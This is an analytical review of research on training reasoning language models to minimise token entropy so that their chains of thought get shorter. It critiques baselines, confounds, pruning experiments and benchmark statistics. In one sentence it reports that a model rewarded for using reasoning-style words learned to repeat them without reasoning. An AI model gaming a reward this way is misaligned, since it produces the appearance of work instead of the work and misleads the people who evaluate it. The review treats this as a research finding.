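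Huang and colleagues compared models from several families on four maths tests and found that models with higher mean entropy wrote longer responses. Problem difficulty could produce this correlation even if entropy had no effect on length, because a hard problem needs more steps and also leaves the model less certain at each step. Giving every model the same questions doesn't rule this out, since those questions are harder for some models than for others. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that harder problems had both longer responses and more high-entropy tokens.

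The same pattern appears among individual responses. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measures token confidence and reports that longer responses had lower confidence in all five reasoning models examined. The correlations ran from −0.23 to −0.42, so confidence accounted for between 5% and 17% of the variation in length. More confident responses were also more often correct, as would be expected if hard questions produced long, uncertain and wrong responses. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the correlation between length and confidence here as well.

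Jiang and colleagues removed the confound by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 16 rollouts per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and compared each longer correct rollout with the shortest correct one in its group. The table gives the average differences in nats.

| Test | Longer minus shortest: mean entropy | Longer minus shortest: 90th percentile of token entropy |
|---|---|---|
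| AIME 2024 | +0.031 | +0.092 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.066 | +0.160 |
| AMC | +0.056 | +0.133 |

Both rollouts in a pair come from the same model and answer the same question correctly, so the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. The gap at the 90th percentile is more than twice the gap in the mean, which fits the idea that longer chains have more or stronger forks. This correlation is the most relevant one because GRPO also compares rollouts for the same question.

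The differences are small. The largest in the table is just over half the 0.12-nat gap between the long and short chains in the worked example. But when every answer in a group is right, GRPO's normalisation can turn even a gap of 0.03 nats into large advantages. The estimates are also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give no standard errors and all the pairs in a group share the same shortest rollout. The differences don't establish cause either, since an early mistake could make a rollout both less certain and longer.

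Xiong and colleagues measured how entropy changes over a chain of thought, rather than its overall level. They split each chain into steps, averaged the entropy within each step and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between a step's position and its entropy. A correlation of +1 means entropy rises at every step, and −1 means it falls at every step. On MATH500, chains with higher correlations were longer in all three models they tested.

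This result supports rewarding falling entropy more directly than it supports rewarding low mean entropy, because the mean ignores the order of the steps. Difficulty is again a possible confound, because the chains answer different problems. If a model can't settle on an answer to a hard problem, its entropy may stay high late in the chain while it keeps writing.

Models are confident about some of the surplus text they write. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a sharp transition from an uncertain region to a confident one, after which models go on writing unnecessary tokens long after they have reached the correct answer. Uniform entropy minimisation does not push a model to cut these tokens, because the reward acts on uncertain text, whether it is surplus or useful.

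### Training with and without the entropy term

Testing whether rewarding low entropy shortens chains requires a comparison between training runs, because correlations in existing text aren't enough. Huang and colleagues trained each of three models on GSM8K twice, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with an entropy term added. The term penalises mean entropy in the chain of thought but rewards entropy in the final answer. The table shows the average number of tokens per response across four maths tests.

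| Model | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO with entropy term | Entropy term's saving over GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,853 | 4,341 (−10.6%) | 3,016 (−37.8%) | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,614 | 7,596 (−11.8%) | 3,498 (−59.4%) | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,751 | 7,113 (−8.2%) | 3,476 (−55.2%) | 51% |

In all three models, most of the shortening came from the entropy term. The averages give AIME24's 30 problems as much weight as GSM8K's 1,319, but the result doesn't depend on this weighting, because responses were 24% to 60% shorter with the entropy term than with GRPO alone on every test for every model.

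This reward differs from uniform minimisation because it gives credit for entropy in the final answer. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a penalty on entropy in both the chain of thought and the final answer, which is closer to uniform minimisation. Its responses became even shorter, so the credit is not what shortens them.

Xiong and colleagues ran uniform minimisation, and the average response became about 69% shorter. They don't report a run that rewarded correctness alone, so that figure includes any shortening from ordinary training. Another of their runs, which comes close to such a control, rewarded correctness plus the fall in entropy from the first step to the last, ignoring the steps in between. It shortened responses by about 14% on MATH500 and 12% on GPQA Diamond, much like the GRPO-only runs of Huang and colleagues. Uniform minimisation shortened them by 69% and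 81% on the same two tests.

They also reversed the objective and rewarded high mean entropy. Responses then averaged between 15,100 and 16,400 tokens on the four tests, close to the limit of 16,384. Changing entropy in either direction therefore changed length, which is good evidence that the effect is causal. It is weaker evidence that entropy affects length by changing how often the model checks its work, because accuracy fell almost to zero and the model was probably writing disordered text that rarely ended.

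The size of the saving may depend on how hard the training questions are. Xiong and colleagues trained models with Huang and colleagues' reward, but on harder problems. Training shortened Qwen3-4B's responses on MATH500 by about 24%, compared with 53% in the original experiment. GRPO's normalisation should produce a difference in this direction, because hard questions produce fewer groups in which every rollout is right. But the two experiments also differed in batch size and in how they sampled the test answers, so question difficulty is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the gap.

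## Which reasoning steps disappear, and whether they were needed

A chain of thought can get shorter by losing whole steps or by using fewer words in each step. Xiong and colleagues measured both in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also counted reflection markers, words that suggest the model is checking or reconsidering. Uniform entropy minimisation led to fewer but wordier steps and far fewer markers. Training with their Entropy Trend Reward, which rewards falling entropy, led to a moderate number of short steps and a moderate number of markers.

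Average chain-of-thought length fell by about 69%, while the average number of tokens per step rose. Since length is the number of steps times the average number of tokens per step, the number of steps must have fallen by roughly 69% or more.

Layout may explain part of this change. Xiong and colleagues start a new step at each blank line, so a model that leaves out blank lines appears to write fewer, longer steps even if it drops no content. In a sample answer from Qwen3-4B trained with the Entropy Trend Reward, a single paragraph contains nearly the whole chain of thought, including five uses of "wait". But merged paragraphs can't explain the fall in total length, so the model must also have dropped a lot of text.

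Huang and colleagues got a different result for tokens per step, which their reward reduced in Qwen3-4B along with the number of steps. On AIME24, the number of thinking steps fell by more than half and total length fell by 66%, so tokens per step fell by less than about a third.

The rewards don't obviously explain the difference, since a model can raise either one by adding predictable padding. But the two teams trained different models, and Huang and colleagues' grade-school problems may have led to a terser style than the harder problems Xiong and colleagues used.

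### What a marker count misses

Xiong and colleagues counted eleven markers: "wait", "alternatively", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternative", "another", "check", "double-check", "oh" and "maybe". The total is only loosely related to the number of checks.

One sample problem asks for the side length of a regular octagon with the same perimeter as a regular hexagon whose sides are 16 cm. Qwen3-8B used 5,140 tokens on it before training with the Entropy Trend Reward and 667 after. The shorter chain contains six marker words but only two checks. In the first check, introduced by "wait" and "check", the model multiplies 8 by 12 again. In the second, introduced by "but" and "wait", it confirms how many sides each shape has. The other two markers are a "hmm" before a multiplication and a "but" in a remark about the diagram.

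The count can also miss checks. "Verify", "confirm" and "make sure" aren't on the list, and a model can substitute its solution back into an equation without labeling the step as a check.

Shorter chains would contain fewer markers even if training had no particular effect on checking. If the number of markers per thousand tokens stayed the same, a chain that is 69% shorter would have 69% fewer markers. Xiong and colleagues compare counts rather than rates, so only a fall of more than 69% would show that training removed proportionally more checks than other text.

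There is separate evidence that models tend to be uncertain when they write checks. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split Qwen2.5-Base-7B's answers to maths problems into sentences and averaged the entropy within each one. Sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check" had higher average entropy than the rest. The pattern also held for a small DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on programming tasks. This correlation doesn't show whether the checks were useful.

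A marker also doesn't guarantee that the model is checking anything. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to reward models for using words typical of reasoning, in which the model learned to repeat the words without doing the reasoning.

### Cutting off the end of the chain

Jiang and colleagues tested whether late checks matter by removing them from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chains of thought on MATH500 and seeing if the answer changed. They split each chain into segments at several high-entropy points, dropped one or more segments from the end, and had the model answer from what remained.

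Dropping the last segment of the chain saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, a loss of one problem out of 500. Dropping the last four segments saved 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, or 43 problems. The last segment was therefore almost unnecessary, but the three before it, which contained 40.6% of the tokens, helped with another 42 problems.

The larger cut is close to the 69% by which uniform minimisation shortened the same model's responses on this test. Training could reduce accuracy less than truncation does, because a trained model can leave out steps anywhere in the chain and still reach an answer, while truncation may stop it before it answers. Still, the result shows that at least some of the last two-thirds of these chains is needed.

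The part of the chain that can be cut with little loss of accuracy may be smaller on harder tests. MATH500 is easy for this model, which probably finds many answers early and spends the rest of the chain confirming them. Jiang and colleagues don't compare their cuts with cuts at arbitrary points, so the experiment doesn't show that high-entropy tokens are especially good places to stop.

### Banning the words

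*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduces NoWait, a method that blocks reflection markers while a model is writing. The researchers ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on the 2025 AIME problems and selected 15 frequent words to ban. NoWait shortened chains by 27% to 51% in five families of models without reducing their usefulness, on ten tests that included questions about images and video.

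*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a softer version, which lowers the scores of eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hold on", "maybe" and "but". This shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens with minimal loss of accuracy on both easy and hard problems. The paper also shows that inserting "wait" once made another "wait" about a hundred times as likely over the next 20 positions. Some markers may therefore be caused by earlier markers rather than by new doubt about the mathematics.

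These results suggest that many announced checks are unnecessary, but accuracy could also stay the same if removing checks makes a model miss some errors while letting it finish other answers before the token limit. In the error analysis of *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, failures due to excessive reflection or truncated responses fell from 86% to 37% when the penalty was on.

The same may happen when training shortens chains of thought. On one chemistry question in Xiong and colleagues' samples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed before training with the Entropy Trend Reward, and 940 afterward.

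Banning a word also doesn't stop the model from checking its reasoning, since it can phrase the check differently. Training against entropy could suppress more of these checks, because it penalises uncertain text whatever the wording.

*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) blocks reflection words only when the model is confident in its reasoning so far. This cut token use by up to 41.9% on four tests while preserving accuracy, which is good evidence that a model can skip checks when it is already confident. Uniform entropy minimisation instead puts the most pressure on passages where the model is unsure, which is where this method leaves the checks in place.

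### Deleting uncertain tokens afterwards

Researchers can also delete part of a finished chain and ask the model to answer from the rest. When Huang and colleagues deleted the highest-entropy tokens, accuracy stayed about the same or improved with 60% of the tokens left, but fell sharply with 40% or fewer, in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The final answers stayed about the same length, so the models apparently didn't compensate by reasoning again in the answer.

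The improvements were probably noise. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar test across six models and several retention rates. Chains reduced to their low-entropy tokens beat the full chain in only 2.5% of the settings, and none of those gains was statistically significant. Keeping low-entropy tokens also keeps most of the numbers, so the test provides little evidence about whether uncertain words are harmful.

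In one example from the same work, the task was to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The researchers kept only the most predictable tenth of a chain written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. What remained was mostly digits and symbols, yet the model gave the right answer, 27. Because 27 was in the remaining text, this kind of test may partly measure whether the answer survives the deletion. But its presence wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers kept only number tokens, the model answered 729 even though 27 appeared several times.

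The deleted text may also have contributed to the answer before the researchers removed it, through its effect on later tokens. A model computes internal values, called activations, for each token, and these depend on all the text before that token. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* compares two versions of each shortened chain. In one, the model computes new activations from the remaining tokens. In the other, the researchers restore those tokens' activations from the full chain. The table shows how much of the chain the six models needed, on average, to keep 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025.

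| Tokens kept | New activations | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Never reached 90% | 9% of the chain |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | Never reached 90% | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

A small share of the tokens was enough with the original activations, probably because these still carried information from the deleted text. Words that look unnecessary in the finished chain may therefore have affected what the model computed at the number tokens.

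Even when the activations are recomputed after a deletion, the remaining text can still benefit from what was deleted. Suppose a model gets 14, writes "wait", finds a sign error and continues with 12. If a researcher then deletes "wait", the corrected 12 remains, but a model trained not to write "wait" might have continued with 14. Deletion can therefore underestimate how much a check helped. It can also overestimate the harm of removing a step, because it leaves disjointed text that the model wouldn't write, whereas training can teach the model to write a short, coherent chain.

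Truncation and word bans avoid the first problem, because later text can't benefit from a check that the researchers cut off or the model never made. Results from these methods are therefore closer to what happens when training removes checks.

### Deleting predictable steps

In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion to Huang and colleagues. They split chains into steps at blank lines, ranked the steps by entropy and replaced the 80% with the lowest entropy with a placeholder. The model then answered from the remaining high-entropy steps. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement, with the share of thinking tokens saved in brackets.

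| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 88.2% → 88.2% (30%) | 63.3% → 56.7% (36%) | 35.7% → 35.7% (37%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 84.4% → 82.2% (31%) | 65.5% → 58.6% (44%) | 58.6% → 51.7% (40%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% (27%) | 79.3% → 81.5% (45%) | 76.9% → 76.0% (41%) |

The three large falls on AIME are only two problems each, too few to mean much individually. The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B is even weaker evidence, because the percentages match 23 correct answers out of 29 before pruning and 22 out of 27 afterwards. The model seems to have solved one problem fewer on a smaller set.

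In larger samples, pruning slightly lowered the 7B model's accuracy. It fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on about 40,000 training problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on another 90,000. With so many problems, these losses are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also used 50 problems to compare three ways of choosing which steps to remove. When they removed the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held until 80% of the steps were gone. When they removed steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was lower than with no chain of thought. They concluded that high-entropy steps contain the essential reasoning.

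This comparison is misleading because it counts steps rather than tokens. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens. Removing 40% of steps at random also removes about 40% of the tokens on average, and accuracy began to fall at about that point in both cases. The 20% of steps with the highest entropy contained the other 60% or so of the tokens, so removing them first deletes most of the chain. Much of the apparent advantage of entropy may be that low-entropy steps are short.

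The definition of entropy may contribute to this. Li and colleagues define a step's entropy first as the sum of its tokens' entropies and then as their average. They recommend the average, but their description of the pruning procedure refers to the formula for the sum. With a sum, a short step can rank as predictable just because it has few tokens.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* fixes the share of tokens instead, and finds that selecting by entropy works no better than selecting at random. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, with at least half of the chain removed, keeping random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 40% to 79% for low-entropy sentences and 60% to 89% for high-entropy ones. The experiment differs from the earlier one in that it divides chains into sentences, uses no placeholder and leaves out the DeepSeek models, but it supports the view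 that the amount of text removed matters more than its entropy.

### The theoretical case for pruning predictable steps

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect predictable steps to be redundant. For a step S and an answer A, they prove that:

I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the step reveals about the answer to someone who already knows every other step. The right side is the step's total entropy. The inequality holds because a step can't reveal more about the answer than the uncertainty that remains about the step itself, and knowing the later steps as well as the earlier ones can only reduce that uncertainty, on average. For a group of steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies.

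The inequality is valid, but it puts no useful limit on the information that pruning removes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. On AIME 2024, pruning removed about 5,750 tokens per chain from the 7B model's reasoning. Even if those tokens averaged only 0.01 nats, their total entropy would be about 57 nats, eight times the maximum for the answer. The deleted steps could therefore, in principle, have contained all the information in the answer.

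A more basic difficulty is that a derivation can be predictable and still necessary, because information differs from computation. Once a model has written "17 × 24 =", the result 408 is fully determined and adds no information in this sense, but the model may still need to write the multiplication out to get it right.

### Tokens and steps

The results of Li and colleagues conflict less with those of Huang and colleagues than they seem to, because both suggest that predictable tokens matter. In a separate test, Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-entropy tokens, rather than steps, from the 14B model's chains, and accuracy fell sharply once 20% of the tokens were gone. Huang and colleagues kept the lowest-entropy tokens, and accuracy held up. These tokens presumably matter because many of them are numbers and parts of formulas.

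A high-entropy step usually contains predictable tokens too. In "Wait, maybe try x = 3, which gives 9 + 6 = 15", the opening is uncertain and the arithmetic is predictable. Deleting only the uncertain tokens keeps the arithmetic, but deleting the whole step removes it. A high-entropy step can therefore be important even if its most uncertain words are not.

Training experiments also suggest that there is more than one way to shorten a chain without losing much accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained three models with Li and colleagues' method to compare it with their own reward. Li's method shortened responses by 20% to 33% and Huang's reward shortened them by 38% to 59%, while both kept average accuracy within about 1.3 points of the original models. The two methods make opposite assumptions about which text is redundant. Their accuracy is probably similar because these chains contain a lot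 of surplus text of both kinds.

### Whether step pruning is entropy minimisation

Xiong and colleagues cite both Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues as earlier examples of entropy minimisation. The description only partly fits Huang and colleagues, because they give credit for entropy in the final answer. It doesn't fit Li and colleagues, who remove predictable steps and keep uncertain ones.

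Suppose a chain has eight steps of 50 tokens each at 0.1 nats per token, and two steps of 300 tokens each at 0.4. Its total entropy is 280 nats over 1,000 tokens, a mean of 0.28. Pruning the eight predictable steps leaves 240 nats over 600 tokens, a mean of 0.40. This lowers total entropy but raises mean entropy, which uniform minimisation is meant to reduce.

The training method of Li and colleagues doesn't reward low entropy either. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate pruned chains and then used GRPO with a reward made up of four parts:

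- 2 points for a right answer
- up to 1 point for skipping a large share of the steps
- a penalty of 1 point for more than 100 skip placeholders
- a penalty of 1 point for a response of more than 3,500 tokens

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning could still have made the model more certain as a side effect, but that was not the objective, so their results shouldn't count as evidence that uniform entropy minimisation is safe. If they are right about which steps matter, uniform minimisation removes steps the model needs.

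### Learning from uncertain tokens

Uncertain tokens may also matter because of what a model learns from them during training. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* tests this by using the DAPO algorithm to train Qwen3 base models, which had not yet had reasoning training. One version of the training used every token to update the model, and the other used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows averages over six maths tests.

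| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% only | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain worked at least as well as training on all of them, and it produced longer responses. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% led to much lower accuracy and also reduced its entropy.

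Part of this result follows from how the updates work. When training reinforces a token, the update to that token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability. That factor is 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.999 and 0.6 for a token with a probability of 0.4. Near-certain tokens therefore change the model very little, however important they are to the reasoning. The experiment shows where learning happens, but because it leaves every token in the text, it doesn't show which tokens an answer can do without.

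Even so, it gives a reason to be cautious about removing uncertainty during training. In an ordinary run with the 14B model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy before training were still among the highest at the end. Tokens that started with the most entropy also tended to gain the most. Training for correct answers thus preserved uncertainty at most points where the reasoning could branch, whereas minimising entropy uniformly rewards the model for becoming more certain at those points or avoiding them.

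Cheng and colleagues tried giving uncertain tokens more weight without excluding the rest. They add a bonus to each token's advantage A:

new advantage = A + min(0.4·H, |A|/2)

H is the token's entropy, and the numbers are the paper's settings for GRPO. In a rollout with an advantage of +1, a token with 0.5 nats of entropy gets an adjusted advantage of 1.2, and one with 1.25 nats or more gets the maximum of 1.5. In a rollout with an advantage of −1, the same tokens get −0.8 and −0.5. Training therefore reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when the answer is right and discourages them less when it is wrong.

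The models wrote longer responses with more checking and no more repetition, and both pass@1 and pass@k improved. Their entropy fell at the points where they chose to check, because reinforcing a choice makes it more probable. Lower entropy at these points therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has stopped checking.

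## Accuracy on maths and science benchmarks

When Xiong and colleagues minimised mean entropy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy over four tests rose from 58.1% to 62.5% and responses became 69% shorter. But the model's scores before this training were unusually low, and other rewards raised accuracy further. Uniform minimisation probably reduces accuracy on hard competition problems, although the tests are too small to measure by how much.

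### The main comparison

Xiong and colleagues trained the model on 7,000 problems from levels 5 to 10 of DeepMath-103K, a collection of maths problems graded by difficulty, and checked that none appeared in the tests. The model wrote five rollouts per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long. In the tests it answered each question once, with greedy decoding and the same token limit, and had to put its final answer in a box for the grading software to find.

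The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Test | Untrained model | Low mean entropy | High mean entropy | Fall in entropy from first step to last | Entropy Trend Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 80.0% (6.6k) | 80.0% (2.1k) | 10.0% (15.1k) | 87.5% (4.9k) | 87.5% (2.4k) |
| AIME24 | 43.3% (11.8k) | 43.3% (5.1k) | 0.0% (16.4k) | 46.7% (10.0k) | 56.7% (4.6k) |
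| MATH500 | 85.0% (4.2k) | 88.2% (1.3k) | 9.0% (15.3k) | 87.8% (3.6k) | 90.6% (1.5k) |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% (11.3k) | 38.3% (2.1k) | 1.5% (16.0k) | 31.8% (10.0k) | 37.4% (2.5k) |
| Average | 58.1% (8.5k) | 62.5% (2.7k) | 5.1% (15.7k) | 63.4% (7.1k) | 68.0% (2.7k) |

Uniform minimisation did not change either competition score, which stayed at 32 of 40 and 13 of 30. It added 16 correct answers on MATH500 and 28 on GPQA Diamond, the science test. The average score rose by 4.3 points, of which 3.5 came from GPQA Diamond.

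Uniform entropy minimisation was 5.6 points less accurate overall than the Entropy Trend Reward, which produced responses of about the same length. The gap was in maths, at 7.5 points on AMC23, 13.3 on AIME24 and 2.4 on MATH500. On GPQA Diamond, uniform minimisation was about a point ahead. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to lost exploration, since uniform minimisation removed far more of the reflection markers. That explanation would fit a loss on competition problems, where a first approach often fails, but it can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

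The collapse under high mean entropy doesn't show that a modest increase would hurt, because most of those responses ran to the token limit.

Some of the 4.3-point rise probably has nothing to do with entropy. The run that rewarded only the fall in entropy from the first step to the last, which is the closest to a correctness-only control, reached 63.4%, slightly more than uniform minimisation. Uniform minimisation used 63% fewer tokens than that run, with little or no change in average accuracy. It solved three fewer problems on AMC23 and one fewer on AIME24, but two more on MATH500 and 13 more on GPQA Diamond.

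### An unusually low baseline

Jiang and colleagues tested the same untrained model and got much higher scores. They sampled 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the results.

| Test | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, sampled | Low mean entropy, greedy | Low mean entropy minus sampled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 43.3% | −9.8 points |
| MATH500 | 85.0% | 92.7% | 88.2% | −4.5 points |
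| GPQA | 24.2% | 48.9% | 38.3% | −10.6 points |

Uniform minimisation made the model less accurate than the sampled baseline on all three tests. The Entropy Trend Reward also loses most of its advantage in this comparison. It scored 3.6 points above the baseline on AIME24, but 2.1 below it on MATH500 and 11.5 below it on GPQA.

The two baselines differ by three problems on AIME24, and the standard error is almost as large, so the difference could be due to chance. The differences on MATH500 and GPQA are several times their standard errors.

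Other results also suggest that the greedy baseline is too low. Its 24.2% on GPQA Diamond is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Under the same test conditions, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 33.3% on AIME24, ten points less than the 7B model. In their work on pruning steps, Li and colleagues measured the untrained 7B model at 63.3% on AIME24.

For comparison, Xiong and colleagues tested NoThink, a prompting method that inserts a statement that the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to its answer. Without any training, this raised the 7B model's score on AIME24 from 43.3% to 56.7%, the same score as with the Entropy Trend Reward. The model still wrote about 8,300 tokens per problem, so it was evidently reasoning in the answer instead. It solved four more problems without its usual chain of thought, so some of those chains were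 probably failing for reasons other than poor mathematics.

### Loops and the token limit

One likely reason is repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They tested several open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and every model looped at low temperature. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, the 1.5B model looped in 76% of its responses and the 32B model in 37%, with the 7B model in between. Models looped less at higher temperatures, and most looped more on hard problems.

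Pipis and colleagues propose an explanation for why greedy decoding is especially vulnerable to looping. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the next step is useful 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of ten possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each a probability of 7%. The restatement keeps its 30% and is now the most probable choice. Greedy decoding picks it, returns to nearly the same situation and picks it again. Sampling leaves the loop 70% of the time at each pass, although it often takes a wrong step.

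A response stuck in a loop reaches the token limit without giving an answer, so it is scored as wrong. The limit can also cut off a sound but long solution. Jiang and colleagues must have allowed responses longer than 16,384 tokens, because their 1.5B baseline averaged 16,645 tokens on AIME24.

A rough calculation suggests how much the token limit could matter on GPQA Diamond. The untrained model's responses averaged 11,300 tokens. If those that finished averaged 6,000, about half of all responses hit the limit. The 24% overall accuracy would then mean that about half of the finished responses were right, close to the 48.9% that Jiang and colleagues measured. After uniform minimisation, the average was 2,100 tokens, so at most 13% of responses can have reached the limit. If the model only guessed on the half of the questions it had previously left unanswered, its score would rise by 12 or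 13 points, compared with the actual rise of 14.1.

Recovering answers this way helps anyone who runs the model with greedy decoding and this limit. But a higher temperature or a larger limit might recover the same answers without any training, so the gain isn't evidence that shorter reasoning is better.

The token limit doesn't fully explain the science scores. NoThink averaged 2,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond but scored only 22.2%. A model trained to meet a length target in its prompt averaged 2,800 tokens and scored 11.6%, far below chance. Few of these responses can have reached the limit, so many probably finished without an answer the grader accepted. The grading code came from a maths dataset and might have marked an answer wrong if the model boxed an option's value instead of its letter. Part of the gain on GPQA Diamond may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected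 form.

### Limits of the comparison between papers

The two baselines differ in more than decoding and token limit. The prompts and grading rules may differ, and Jiang and colleagues call their science test only "GPQA", which could mean the full set. For the untrained 7B model, they report 55.3% on a test they call AMC, while Xiong and colleagues report 80.0% on AMC23. Such a large gap in the opposite direction suggests different questions or stricter grading.

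Another pair of baselines suggests how much such details matter. Xiong and colleagues measured untrained Qwen3-4B at 90.6% on MATH500, while Huang and colleagues measured it at 85.4%. The 5.2-point gap is larger than the 4.5 points that uniform minimisation appears to lose on that benchmark.

The comparisons can still set rough bounds if decoding and the token limit are the only differences that matter, and if they lower the scores of both models but lower the untrained model's more. The comparison within one paper then gives the upper bound, because the baseline score is lowered more than the trained model's. The comparison between papers gives the lower bound, because only the trained model's score is lowered. Ignoring sampling error, the true effect of uniform minimisation would lie between −9.8 and 0 points on AIME24, −4.5 and +3.2 on MATH500, and −10.6 and +14.1 on GPQA.

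These ranges are consistent with a gain on MATH500 and GPQA but not on AIME24. Sampling several answers from the trained model, with a larger token limit, would narrow the ranges and would take little compute.

### The number of problems between the rewards

Comparing uniform minimisation with the Entropy Trend Reward avoids the baseline problem, because both trained models produced short responses and were tested on the same questions. However, there were very few questions.

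| Test | Low mean entropy | Entropy Trend Reward | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 32 of 40 | 35 of 40 | +7.5 points | 8.2 points |
| AIME24 | 13 of 30 | 17 of 30 | +13.3 points | 12.8 points |
| MATH500 | 441 of 500 | 453 of 500 | +2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 of 198 | 74 of 198 | −1.0 point | 4.9 points |

No difference is much larger than its standard error. The average gap of 5.6 points has a standard error of about 4. Three problems on AMC23 and four on AIME24 account for 5.2 of those 5.6 points, because the average weights every test equally, regardless of size. Weighting every question equally gives scores of 73.2% and 75.4%, a gap of 2.2 points.

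These standard errors treat the two sets of answers as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them problem by problem would be more sensitive. Even in the most favourable case, the Entropy Trend Reward's model solved every AIME24 problem the other did plus four more. If each of those four problems were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour this one by chance one time in 16.

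Results also vary under greedy decoding, although in principle it always gives the same output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the untrained 7B model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 points on AIME24 and 1.04 on MATH500. The standard deviation of response length on a typical AIME24 problem was about 9,200 tokens.

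The cause is rounding error, which varies because computers add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. This can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. In one example, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once a single token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. On AIME24, no problem got the same response from all 12 set-ups, and the responses first differed after 46 tokens on average. With 32-bit arithmetic, every set-up got the same score on that test.

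*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer model, though for only one prompt. Qwen3-8B's greedy output changed at token 58 when the model processed the prompt in a batch of eight identical copies instead of alone.

If Xiong and colleagues used the 16-bit format, running the baseline on a different graphics card could have changed its AIME24 score by nearly three problems. Scores should vary less for models trained for low entropy, because their top candidates for the next token are less often nearly tied, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test any such models.

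Training adds further variation. The Entropy Trend Reward has a momentum setting that controls how long each change in entropy keeps counting. Xiong and colleagues report results for five values:

| Momentum | AIME24 | Average over four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.9 | 56.7% | 68.0% |
| 0.95 | 56.7% | 66.0% |
| 0.99 | 46.7% | 63.5% |

The AIME24 score rises from eight problems solved at 0.8 to 17 at 0.9. The mean score over the five settings is 45%, barely above the 43.3% for uniform minimisation. Xiong and colleagues judged 0.9 the best value from scores on these same tests, which favours the Entropy Trend Reward in the main comparison.

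The advantage over uniform minimisation at a momentum of 0.9 is probably real, but it may be smaller than 5.6 points. Four versions of the model were trained at this setting, differing in how many weights the training could change. They averaged 65.0%, 68.0%, 67.8% and 68.0% over the four tests, compared with 62.5% for uniform minimisation.

### The accuracy–efficiency score

Xiong and colleagues summarise each method with an accuracy–efficiency score, which adds the relative length saved to five times the relative change in accuracy:

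(L₀ − L)/L₀ + 5 · (A − A₀)/A₀

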